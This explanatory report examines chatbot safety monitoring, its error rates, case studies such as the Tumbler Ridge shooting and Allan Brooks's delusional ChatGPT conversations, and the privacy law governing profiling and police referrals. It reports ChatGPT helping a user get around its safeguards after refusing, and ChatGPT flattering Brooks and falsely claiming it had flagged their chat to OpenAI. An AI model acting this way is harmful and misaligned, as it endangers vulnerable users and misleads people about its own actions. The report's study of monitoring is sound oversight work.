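Suppose a company checks a million conversations and its monitor raises 6,000 alarms. Reviewers read 500 of these and confirm 300, so precision is 60% and about 3,600 of the alarms are real. They also read 2,500 conversations without an alarm and find 5 with serious faults, so the monitor probably missed about 2,000. Its recall is therefore about 3,600 out of 5,600, or 64%. Because five missed faults are too few for a precise estimate, the true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 85%. A larger sample would narrow the range.

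The totals would be more useful if companies broke them down by model version, language, type of fault and length of conversation. A figure for the fortieth turn could show drift that would be lost in an average over mostly short chats. Companies could also report what they did about each fault, such as pausing an agent or withdrawing a model version, and how many users had already received the bad answers.

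A company would learn very little from the same audit about the violent users it had missed. They are so rare that a random sample of 2,500 unflagged users would almost certainly include none. The company is more likely to learn of such a user from an arrest or an attack.

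## Individual cases of missed attackers, wrongly accused users and harmed users

Much of what outsiders know about serious mistakes comes from individual cases, and some kinds of mistake are more likely to become public than others. A missed attacker becomes known through the attack, but a wrongly accused user has to tell a reporter about a humiliating suspicion, and a user harmed by a chatbot may have to share private conversations. These cases can show how a system failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

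### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided against telling the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

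About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case, according to The Standard's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has said it limits such alerts to imminent risks because alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm.

Accounts of OpenAI's threshold for a referral differ by one word. The Standard quotes a company statement about a "credible or imminent plan", while O'Leary's letter and Mother Jones (2026) both have "credible and imminent". Under the stricter "and" wording, a credible plan with no date would not lead to a referral.

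The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return did not catch.

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and gave the account to the police.

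In her letter, written sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today, because its criteria had become more flexible. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026).

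The public learned little about ChatGPT's side of the conversations until September 2026, when Mark Follman of Mother Jones published an account based on large parts of both chat histories. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. ChatGPT sometimes refused or pushed back. At other times it reportedly wrote violent scenarios it had first declined to write, discussed how an attack might unfold, and helped the user get around its safeguards. The user had also written long fantasies about mass killing, talked of becoming notorious, and uploaded graphic pictures of violence and self-harm.

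OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that his article does not disclose its sources, so what ChatGPT answered is less certain than the ban and the decision not to refer.

### What failed at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's detection worked on the first account, which its automated system flagged and human reviewers read eight months before the attack. The company later made mistakes with the referral threshold, the second account and ChatGPT's answers, and each would need a different remedy.

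Whether the threshold was wrong depends on how many other accounts looked like this one. Suppose one in 1,000 such accounts belonged to someone who would go on to kill. Under the rule for acting on a flag, OpenAI should refer all of them only if failing to refer a killer is at least 999 times as bad as a wrongful police visit. Many people would accept that ratio for an attack with eight victims. But if the police could stop only one such attack in four, the attack would have to be about 4,000 times as bad as the visit to justify the referrals.

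Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Follman's findings cover both accounts, including exchanges on the day of the attack, so the reviewers in June 2025 could not have read all of it. And when O'Leary said that OpenAI would now refer the account, the company already knew what the user had done.

OpenAI could test its new criteria more fairly by removing identifying details from the June 2025 conversations and mixing them with conversations from other accounts it had banned over violence. Reviewers who did not recognise the case would then use the criteria to choose which accounts to refer to the police. The criteria would look workable if the reviewers chose this account and ten others, but if they chose it along with 5,000 others, the police might be unable to investigate them all.

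O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. Reviewing those bans under the newer criteria might have led to a referral in time.

According to Follman, the user told ChatGPT on the second account what had happened to the first, which may have been the evidence needed to link the two. A system that detected this could have started a search for the banned account without relying on payment or device details. It would also flag many harmless people complaining about a ban, so such a remark would justify only further checking. Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and has received no answer.

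Model monitoring would have been most useful for checking ChatGPT's answers. A monitor that compared each refusal with the answer that followed could have detected ChatGPT giving in, without having to decide whether the user was a novelist or a killer. OpenAI could then have blocked those answers or ended the chats. The user would still have had her guns and her wish to kill, and the transcripts cannot show whether the answers made the attack more likely or more deadly.

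Some of the planning may also have happened outside the chats, where neither design could have detected it. On October 14, 2026, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the shooter, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article. If the charge is true, a police investigation in 2025 might have uncovered evidence that OpenAI could not have found in any chat.

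An earlier attack may have involved a different failure. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified an account associated with the Florida State University shooter shortly after the April 2025 attack. If nothing had flagged that account beforehand, reviewers would have had no case to consider, and a lower referral threshold would have made no difference.

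### The father Google reported to the police

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse flagged them.

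Once a human moderator confirmed that flagged photos met the legal definition of abuse material, Google's procedure was to lock the account, search it for more such material and report the user to NCMEC. Mark lost his account two days after taking the pictures. He also lost his email, contacts, more than a decade of photos and, because Google was his phone company, his phone number. He could no longer receive the security codes for many of his other accounts.

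The San Francisco police obtained search warrants for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator decided that no crime had occurred and tried to tell him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked because Google had closed his account. He learned of the investigation from a letter in December, ten months after it began.

In his first appeal, Mark explained the infection, and Google refused within days without giving a reason. He included the police report in a second appeal, and Google refused again. The company later told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They had also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning, but he could no longer open the video to check.

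A father in Houston had almost the same experience a day after Mark's troubles began. He had taken the photos at a paediatrician's request, and a detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the doctor. Google didn't restore his account either, and a spokesperson said the company stood by both decisions.

The reporter, who had seen Mark's photos, thought flagging them was understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. But Google was wrong about why Mark had taken them. The photos couldn't show that a nurse had asked for them, so the useful evidence was in the family's dealings with their doctor. When Google reported Mark, it turned its judgement about the photos into an accusation against him.

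Model monitoring could not have been used here, because Mark was storing photos, not talking to a model. The case is evidence about what happens after a system flags a user, particularly review and appeal. Google could have reduced the harm without weakening its classifier, for example by leaving his phone service running during the investigation, telling him what the reviewers had found, and giving real weight to the police report.

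Two fathers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the EFF, a digital rights group that opposes this kind of scanning, cites two larger counts. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known abuse material. Manual review confirmed the material in only 31 of them (41%), so even matching against known files can produce many mistakes. Facebook studied 150 reported accounts and found that 75% had sent images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage. Those images may still have been real abuse material, so Facebook's figure doesn't measure how often files were misidentified.

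A later Google case shows the same distinction, although this time the file did contain child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing the material was in it. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he could not get back into his accounts for months.

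Restoring accounts more readily would help people like these, but it could return access to someone dangerous. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* covers a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI restored her stalker's full access to ChatGPT. She also alleges that the chatbot told him she was manipulative and he was justified. If she is right, OpenAI misjudged the user and failed to correct the model, and better replies might have reduced the danger even with his account open.

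### Users Anthropic reported over their chats

Police have received several reports from Anthropic about Claude users since the summer of 2026. One concerns a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. According to the arrest report, she wrote on September 26 that she would attack a sheriff's office (TechSpot, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*, 2026). Investigators say a message the next day mentioned a new gun (Downing, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, 2026). She now faces a felony charge.

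According to the arrest report, Anthropic's safety systems flagged the alleged threats, people reviewed them, and the case then went to the police. OpenAI's procedure follows much the same order. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

If the report is accurate, the second message made the first more worrying, and a system that judged each message alone could have missed the connection. But people write things in diaries that they would never do or say to anyone, and there has been a charge but no conviction. The case can't yet count as either a correct referral or a false accusation.

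A San Francisco case is even less clear. Anthropic told the police that a user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the local newspaper The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. The police did not detain or charge him. Al Jazeera says Anthropic contacted the police in August 2026, but Common Dreams puts it a year earlier.

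The man may have been telling the truth, but someone who meant the threat would have had the same reason to call it a joke. Boguslaw reports in The American Prospect that Anthropic refused to show the police the man's messages, citing internal policy. This kept the conversation private, but the police had to rely on the company's description and could not see whether Claude had challenged him, laughed along or encouraged him. The police in San Francisco had neither side of the conversation, whereas the lawyer in OpenAI's Brazilian case complains that investigators lacked the chatbot's replies.

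Anthropic was also both the accuser and the alleged target. A company has good reason to protect its staff, but it may take a threat against its own chief executive more seriously than the same words about a stranger. Boguslaw quotes Anthropic as saying it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behaviour over time. That is a form of profiling, although he does not establish whether the process draws on conversations with Claude.

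If Claude answered both users calmly and discouraged violence, a monitor that checked only its replies would have found nothing wrong in either case. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. If so, human reviewers have to make that judgement with little more evidence than the model had.

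### Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, was 47 and had no history of mental illness when he started to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Nolan (2025), in *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, a report for Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that his conversation with ChatGPT ran to a million words over 300 hours. ChatGPT kept confirming his ideas and led him to think that the world's technological infrastructure was in immediate danger. The episode lasted about three weeks. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him abandon the belief.

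Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the conversation and published an analysis of it in October 2025. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study users' emotional well-being and had released that March. Each classifier checks for one pattern, such as a chatbot always validating what the user feels. The TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that OpenAI had called the project a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in practice.

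Futurism reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness". This is model monitoring, because the classifiers measured what ChatGPT wrote.

A simple alarm could have used such labels, going off when at least 15 of the last 20 replies showed unwavering agreement. If each reply independently has an 85% chance of showing it, the alarm has a 93% chance of going off after the first 20 replies. In a conversation where that chance is only 30%, a given set of 20 replies would set off the alarm about once in 23,000 times. Real replies are not independent, so both figures are only rough.

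The calculation also depends on how often the classifiers flag ordinary conversations, which Adler's analysis does not report. He chose a conversation that he already knew had gone wrong. If ChatGPT at that time agreed just as firmly with people planning a holiday, the same alarm would have gone off constantly. The shares also don't show when the pattern began, which matters because an alarm on the second day could have spared Brooks most of the three weeks, while one on the nineteenth day would have come too late to help much.

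OpenAI could have responded to an early alarm by changing ChatGPT's replies, suggesting a new chat, or sending his main claims to a second model that had not read the conversation. Gemini's role in this case makes the last option plausible, though we can't tell from one case how often it would work. A false alarm would have done little more than give another user an unnecessary second opinion.

Adler found another fault that a monitor could have detected with much more certainty. ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing his delusions and for psychological distress (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could have found the error by checking its own records for such a report, without interpreting anyone's state of mind. The false assurance may also have discouraged Brooks from seeking help, since he had reason to think that people at the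 company already knew.

User profiling would have had much less evidence at the start. *AI driven psychosis* (2025), a medical journal article that describes Brooks's case among others, notes that he had no history of mental illness, and his early messages might have looked like those of any enthusiastic amateur mathematician. His hours were much more unusual. He used ChatGPT for 300 hours in three weeks, or about 14 hours a day, which a system could have detected without reading his messages. Programmers and people sharing an account may have similar totals, so long hours would justify checking ChatGPT's replies but not concluding that the user was ill.

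What happened to Brooks may not be unusual, although few users have made their conversations available for study as he did. Santa Clara University cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people a week. The estimate does not separate people whom ChatGPT drew into a delusion from people who were already ill, so we can't tell from it or from Brooks's case how many others had a similar experience.

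A harmed user can also become dangerous to others. The same medical article mentions Stein-Erik Soelberg, who allegedly killed his mother and himself after conversations with AI chatbots had fuelled his paranoia. If that account is right, correcting the chatbots' replies early might have protected both of them. By the time a system could detect violent intent, Soelberg might have needed help from a person as well as corrected replies.

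### Biologists who lost their accounts

CNN reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked the accounts of biologists who evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Their case is harder to classify than the others. Both behaviors would be relevant to a system that profiles users, but both can have innocent explanations. A scientist in an unsupported country may simply want to use Claude, and one who expects a refusal may describe a legitimate project vaguely.

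Model monitoring would start with what Claude had told the scientists. If it had given detailed answers it should have withheld, the first failure was Claude's, and a later ban would not retract the information. If it had given only harmless answers, a ban over suspected weapons work would rest almost entirely on Anthropic's judgement of the scientists. A public account of such a ban would therefore be much more useful if it stated, without technical detail, whether the user had already received dangerous help.

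## What privacy and AI law allows

EU law regulates judgements about people more strictly than checks on a model, although both usually involve reading what users wrote. US law gives companies much more choice. In Canada, the dispute is mainly about whether companies should have to tell the police when they suspect a user of planning violence.

### Profiling and sensitive data in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), applies to almost anything a company does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. According to *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, this covers predictions as well as the analysis of existing characteristics.

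The GDPR's definition of profiling is narrower than user profiling in general because it requires automation. A human reviewer who reads a threat and concludes that its writer is dangerous isn't profiling under this definition, though using a classifier to pick out the conversation may count.

Profiling is lawful if the company has one of the grounds listed in the GDPR. The most likely ground is a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests do not outweigh, such as keeping the service safe. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company can have such an interest in telling the authorities about a possible crime or threat in an individual case. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, justify collecting its users' data on the ground that it wants to help the police. A company could therefore more easily defend reporting a threat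 that its safety checks found than searching everyone's old chats for suspects.

Article 9 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle because it prohibits processing data that reveals someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that this includes data from which such facts can be deduced. A note that a user has stopped sleeping and may be suicidal is almost certainly health data.

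Article 9 makes an exception for explicit consent, which could cover a feature that users sign up for, such as OpenAI's trusted contacts. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user typing a message about suicide usually can consent. A legitimate interest is not an exception, so a company that wants to detect suicidal users without asking them would probably need an EU or national law that permits this in the public interest.

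Article 10 also restricts data about criminal offences. It is less clear whether a reviewer's unproven suspicion counts as such data.

### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

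A company whose software only produces a score can still be subject to Article 22, even if somebody else makes the final decision. The Court of Justice established this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

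That case involved two organisations, whereas at OpenAI a flag passes from software to staff within one company. EU data protection authorities apply a similar idea in that situation too, counting human involvement only if the reviewer has real authority to change the outcome. In the earlier invented example with a billion users, reviewers dismissed about 99% of the flags, so the flags determined which conversations they read but not whom they suspected. If they had approved 99%, the software would in effect have made the decisions.

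| Action | Profiling under Article 4(4)? | Likely to fall under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Yes, if software evaluated the user | Only if no human really decided and the loss seriously affects the user |
| Account-level check | Yes, if it depends on an assessment of the user's past behaviour | Usually not, because a delay is a small effect, but a long restriction on someone's work might count |
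| Referral | Probably, when software first flags the user | Not if staff investigate and decide, but possibly if software sends reports that the police rely on |

Many bans are probably automated. Spending five minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would have taken about a thousand full-time reviewers all six months. A hobbyist who can switch to another chatbot may not be affected enough for Article 22 to apply. A programmer whose business depends on Claude has a stronger case. Anthropic could answer that the ban was necessary for its contract with the programmer, but it would then have to offer a human review.

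A referral judged on its own facts is easier to defend under Article 22, because OpenAI describes several stages of human judgement before a referral is made. The rules on legitimate interests and sensitive data still apply to everything the company collected leading up to it.

### The changes under negotiation

The EU may soon amend these rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has changed its position on Article 22 at least once. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the Commission's changes to the article. By May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again included a change. Under that draft, a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if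 a human could have made it. A June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains similar wording. The change would make automated bans easier to defend, although users would keep the right to human intervention.

The Council agreed on its negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. On November 17, netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, companies have to comply with the existing text of the GDPR.

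Another proposed change could help companies justify both designs. The privacy group noyb says the Council's position would have the law presume that a company has a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". noyb opposes this presumption because it could cover almost any use. Article 9's limits on sensitive data would still apply. The Council also plans to exempt sensitive data that ends up in AI systems incidentally. Its May draft does not extend this exemption to sensitive data that users enter in their prompts, so a company that records users' suicidal remarks could not rely on it.

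### Predicting crime under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits and characteristics. AI may still support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

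The ban is meant to prevent risk scores based entirely on a person's traits, such as a score given to a chatbot user because he is lonely, angry and interested in guns, and so resembles past attackers. If another user writes that he will shoot his former manager on Friday and asks how to get past the front desk, a case against him would start from his own words. Anyone can verify that he wrote them, but their link to a crime depends on whether he meant them. The exception for objective facts therefore does not settle how to treat a novelist who writes the same words for a story.

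The ban can apply to private companies, but the Commission interpreted it narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines. Under them, the ban covers a company that predicts crime on behalf of the police, or because the law requires it to assess the risk of particular offences, such as money laundering. It does not cover a company that profiles its customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests, when the prediction of a crime is only incidental.

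On that reading, a chatbot provider that blocks likely fraudsters to protect its service is probably outside the ban. A provider that scores users to decide whom to report for planned violence is harder to classify, because the score's main purpose is to predict a crime. It would have a good defence if its staff acted on specific threats rather than on traits. Oddly, under the guidelines, a government requirement to assess which users might become violent would bring chatbot providers closer to the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

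The EU has since amended the AI Act, with the Council giving final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reported that the amendments affected the rules on prohibited practices as well as those on high-risk systems. A provider would therefore have to check Article 5(1)(d) of the amended Act before relying on the guidelines.

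### Reasons, complaints and reports under the Digital Services Act

Someone who loses an account in the EU may have further rights under the Digital Services Act. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends or closes an account because of what a user posted must state the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when it withdraws part of a service. In February, OpenAI moved some Codex users to a weaker model without telling them. If a court decided that this counts as withdrawing part of a service, OpenAI could not lawfully do it to European users without notice.

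Article 20 also requires the company to offer a free complaints procedure for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, and the company can't decide complaints by software alone.

How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, and saved chats arguably fit that description. But Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which also distribute that information to the public, and a private chat is not public. A chatbot provider might therefore have to give reasons for a ban but not run a complaints procedure. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Act, which suggests that it accepts some of these duties.

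The Act also requires hosting services to report dangerous users. Under Article 18, they must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is only likely to happen. If saved chats count as hosted information, this threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the suspected crime need not be imminent.

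However, the Act does not oblige companies to look for such information. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store, and the preamble states that the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A company that happens to find a credible threat may have to report it, but it cannot use that duty to justify scoring all its users.

### Whether model monitoring avoids privacy law

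Monitoring the model only partly avoids these problems. Although the company is inspecting its own product, an AI judge still has to read the user's messages, and those of the sleepless man in the forty-turn conversation contain health data. The company already needs a legal ground for using those messages to answer him, but that ground may not cover auditing the chatbot afterwards.

Monitoring the model has legal advantages over profiling the user. A judge model can score the reply without evaluating the user, so the company isn't profiling them. Correcting a reply is also unlikely to affect the user significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company monitoring its model can delete the conversation after scoring it and keep a count of faults that nobody could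 trace to the user. To connect a threat from last month with a question from today, the company has to keep the threat.

A company would lose these advantages if it stored the scores under user IDs or let staff use them to choose whom to investigate. *Magnet* reads only the chatbot's answers, but its record of the components each user has obtained is still information about that user.

Courts have not settled whether the activations a model computes from a person's messages are personal data. The test is whether information relates to an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy candidate named Nowak, the Court of Justice held that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments on the exam script were therefore Nowak's personal data, even though they also expressed the examiner's opinion.

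Activations could also be personal data, because they can reflect what the user has just written and, as Chen and colleagues found, the user's traits. While the conversation is running, the company can usually link them to an account. If it uses a probe to decide whether a user is malicious, both the purpose and the effect of doing so concern that user.

A company could reasonably argue that the projection used in activation capping is not personal data, because the system can adjust the answer and discard the projection without anybody learning anything about the user. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a file on someone's residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. The company could compare the projection to that analysis because it describes how the model handled the message. The comparison is weaker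 once the company stores the projection under the user's account, where it looks more like an examiner's comment on an exam script, which the Court later held to be the candidate's personal data.

Whether activations are personal data may also depend on who holds them. OpenAI knows whose account they came from, but an outside auditor who received them without names might be unable to find out. The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR to state that information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Council rejected that change, and White reports that the Council would keep the existing definition and add standards for data from which a company has removed identifying details. Keeping the definition would not settle the question, because the Court of Justice already considers whether the recipient can identify someone.

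### Disclosure and searches in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. A company can usually profile its users if it follows its own terms and the laws of the states it operates in. Federal law regulates more closely what the company may disclose to the authorities.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public can disclose them. An emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require the provider to do so, so OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user would not have breached this rule.

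The exception's wording fits some cases badly. A user who describes a wish to attack a school, but gives no date, may be dangerous without creating an emergency that requires immediate disclosure. The exception also refers to US federal, state and local agencies, which may be one reason OpenAI told the FBI about the Brazilian farmer instead of contacting the Brazilian police directly.

It is unclear whether the Act protects chatbot conversations. Congress wrote it with email and remote computing in mind, and a message to a chatbot has no human recipient. Its restriction on companies that store and process data for customers does not cover a company that is also allowed to access the content for other purposes. This could exclude a chatbot provider whose terms let it train models on conversations. If the Act does not apply, the company has even more freedom to disclose conversations.

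The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, binds the government and not private companies. A company's search counts as a government search only if the company acts as the government's instrument. Courts consider how much the government encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. OpenAI can point to its own reasons for scanning chats, such as protecting its users and its reputation.

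US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that this reporting duty did not turn searches by Yahoo and Facebook into government searches. If Congress required AI companies to scan every chat for violent plans, defendants could argue much more convincingly that the scans were warrantless government searches.

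Whether a company's staff have viewed a file can also affect whether police may open it without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and a police officer opened them without a warrant. No Google employee had looked at those attachments, so the same appeals court held that the officer had gone further than Google's own search. Two other appeals courts have accepted similar police searches.

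If applied to chatbots, *Wilson* would favour referrals that a human has reviewed, so human review would protect prosecutions as well as users. If an OpenAI investigator reads twenty messages and sends them to the police, the officers who read them see only what the company has already seen. If the company also sent two years of chats that only a classifier had processed, the police might need a warrant to read them.

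### Canadian law after Tumbler Ridge

Canadian privacy law allows a company to report a dangerous user but does not generally require it to. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that companies "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law.

Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law, a company can tell a government institution about a suspected breach of the law without informing the user. A separate ground allows it to disclose information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but the company must then tell the user in writing without delay. That notice gives a wrongly reported user a chance to respond, but it could also alert a user who is about to attack someone.

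After the attack, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change its approach quickly. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes several critics of a compulsory reporting rule. Michael Geist, a law professor, compared it to asking Google to monitor emails and report on them, and thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded reasonable. He would start by making companies publish their standards. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, said police often lack the expertise to assess such material, including messages from people with mental health problems.

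Much of the disagreement is about the word "imminent". Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer quoted by Q107, warned that a lower threshold could stigmatise innocent people and that one set too high would miss real threats. The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), when it allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a client's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, even though legal privilege protected their conversation. The court asked whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, and held that a threat could be urgent without a particular date. A reporting law that took this approach could cover a detailed plan with no date but exclude a vague fantasy.

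Psychiatrist Vincent Paquin pointed to another model, a California law that requires large AI companies to report potentially catastrophic uses to the state, but it would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to Q107, the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the attack did not reach that threshold.

On September 21, 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages for its recovery costs and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act. More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought their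 own cases.

The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In early December, a California judge ordered the conversations made public in the lawsuits (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The conversations could show how much of the province's case concerns what OpenAI knew about the user and how much concerns what ChatGPT told her.

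British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the provincial government that is suing OpenAI, has also ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation related to the shooting. OpenAI asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order, according to the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (October 30, 2026). That case is about the commissioner's access to documents, so the court could decide it without ruling on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

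### How a duty to warn affects the choice of design

The best-known duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In 1980, the same court found no duty to warn when a released offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim.

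A chatbot company, unlike a therapist, has no professional relationship with its users, and someone planning a school shooting may never name a victim. Plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI employed people to assess how dangerous users were and had already assessed this user. If courts accept that argument, companies that profile their users more carefully will have a stronger duty to warn.

The company's response would depend on what triggers the duty. If the duty covers only what the company actually knows, the company has a reason not to look. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict, told Q107 that social media companies had cut safety staff for a similar reason: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." If the duty also covers what the company should have known, it has a reason to read more conversations, keep them longer and link users' accounts.

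A duty to warn also changes how sure the company needs to be before it reports someone. Suppose the company pays an average of $50 million in damages when it fails to report a planner. The table applies the earlier cost rule to the billion-user example for three invented costs of a wrongful report.

| Cost to the company of a wrongful report | Report above | Users it would report |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.01% | everyone the detector flags, about 1 million |
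| $500,000 | 1% | those left after human review, about 10,900 |
| $5 million | 9% | nobody |

If the law penalizes a company only for missing attackers, the company protects itself by reporting about a thousand innocent people for every person planning an attack. Data protection law adds fines and compensation for wrongful reports, and it limits what the company may collect. But if these cost too much, the company will report nobody, even after careful review. In each case, harm to the people reported or attacked affects the company's decision only as far as the company has to pay for it.

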